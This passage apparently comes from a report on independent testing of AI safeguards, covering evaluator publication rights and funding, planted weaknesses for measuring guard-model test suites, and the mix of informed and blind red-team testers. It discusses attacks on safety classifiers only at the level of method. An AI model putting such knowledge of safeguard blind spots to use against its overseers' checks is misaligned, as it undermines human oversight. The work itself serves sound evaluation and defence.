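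Publication rights affect how much the public can learn from independent testing. Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can redact METR's reports but can't veto them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and which findings depended on them. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR acknowledges that much of it has several plausible interpretations.

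The terms Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, are similar in some ways. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI's principles also allow time to fix problems before publication, which is sensible for a security flaw but means readers learn of it later.

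Funding is the least settled part of evaluator independence. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no established system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. An evaluator that invests that much alongside a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even without owning shares.

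Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR is small, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

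That objection is mainly about whether METR would and could stand up to Anthropic. But even an honest evaluator could share a developer's blind spots, because people who talk to developers every day may come to worry about the same risks. METR also works inside both companies, so both assessments could miss a threat that it overlooks. SecureBio, another of Anthropic's evaluators, had already helped with the company's biological threat model and tests. An evaluator can have complete technical access and still add few new ideas about which threats to test for.

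### Planting weaknesses on purpose

Planting faults measures how good an existing test suite is, while the practices so far try to make a better one. In mutation testing, software engineers make many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate mistake, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to". They run the test suite on every copy and calculate the percentage of copies that fail at least one test, which is the percentage of planted mistakes the suite caught.

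The hypothetical team could do something similar by training ten extra guard models, each without the prompts for one heading. If a model that has never seen a fraud prompt scores as well as the original, either the suite is bad at detecting that weakness or the model has learned to recognise fraud from the other headings. The team could find out which by testing the model on a few dozen new fraud prompts. Retraining a small guard model is practical, since each of Sangfor's took about six hours on eight processors. Retraining a large chatbot would take far more computing.

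Two experiments already work this way, although the researchers did not describe them as planting faults. In Akhi's experiment, withholding some types of attack left a weakness that the random split missed and the separate test exposed.

Sangfor's guard model is the other example. Its original version can be treated as the latest version with six weaknesses added. The two versions differ by an average of 40 points on the six tests from real traffic, but by only 1.5 points on the six public benchmarks, and the weaker version scores slightly higher on one of those benchmarks. A developer who used only the public benchmarks would hardly have noticed the difference. Ming and colleagues chose these threats partly because existing guard models struggle with them, so the contrast is probably larger than it would be for a typical weakness.

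Engineers also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. If a suite finds eight of ten planted faults and 20 real ones, it has presumably found about 80% of the real ones, which leaves about five of 25 still to find. The estimate depends on the planted faults being as hard to find as the real ones. In the railway signalling experiment, some planted faults were much harder to find than others, so planting different ones could have given a very different estimate.

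Planted faults are also limited to what someone thought of. A team that removes its ten headings one at a time never tests for a heading it missed, and a perfect result would only confirm that the suite covers those ten. Past incidents are a better source of faults because nobody had to think of them in advance. A developer could recreate the gap in Anthropic's classifiers by switching them off for a group of test accounts and measuring how long it takes anyone to notice.

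### Knowing the design without adopting the list

Independence seems to conflict with adaptive testing. Inside knowledge helped both Nasr and colleagues and the government experts who attacked Anthropic's classifiers, but it can also lead testers to search only where the developers looked.

The conflict is smaller if testers treat information about how the safeguard works differently from information about what the developer decided to worry about. To attack the safeguard well, a tester needs to know what text each classifier reads, what scores it gives and how the parts fit together. The developer's concerns are set out in documents such as the taxonomy, the threat model and the grading rules. A tester who reads these before designing tests may test only what they cover.

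Salako and Strigini's work supports sharing some information. They point out that clarifying a specification for both teams removes a likely cause of faults in each program, even if it also gives the teams the same view of the problem. They also warn that removing a common influence helps only if everything else stays the same. For example, two teams that share test cases would become more independent if they stopped testing, but their programs would be worse. Similarly, a tester who knows nothing about a safeguard is very independent but may find very little.

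Another of their theorems is a reason to use both kinds of tester. If two methods are equally good when a developer uses either one twice, then using one of each is at least as good. Suppose that half of a safeguard's weaknesses are flaws in its design and half are missing harms. Informed testers overlook 40% of the design flaws and 80% of the missing harms, and for testers who work blind the figures are the other way round. The share of weaknesses that both teams overlook is:

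| Teams | Calculation | Overlooked by both |
|---|---|---|
| Two informed | (0.4² + 0.8²) / 2 | 40% |
| Two blind | (0.8² + 0.4²) / 2 | 40% |
| One of each | 0.4 × 0.8 | 32% |

The mixed pair does better because the covariance between its teams' misses is negative. If informed testers were better at finding both kinds of weakness, two informed teams could be the better choice.

A developer can't always share its design without also sharing its list of harms. Anthropic's constitution, for instance, is part of both. In that case, the tester can write their own list of harms and give a copy to a third party before reading the constitution and starting to attack. The two lists can then be compared, and the developer can explain whether it allowed a missing harm on purpose, left it to another safeguard, or never thought of it. The tester should also be free to report harmful answers that earn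 no points under the developer's rubric, since otherwise the grading would limit the tester to the developer's list.

| Practice | Shared ingredient it removes | What can stay shared |
|---|---|---|
| Second taxonomy and generator | Category definitions and the generator's habits | Harms that one team overlooks twice |
| Tests from real traffic | Invented examples | The reviewers' idea of what is harmful |
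| Public red-teaming | The in-house team's attack methods | The organisers' scenarios and categories |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer's role as sole judge of the results | The scope, and the concerns of a small field |
| Planted weaknesses | None, but they show what a suite can detect | The imagination of whoever plants them |
| Informed testers with their own list | Categories | The grading rules, if the developer sets them |
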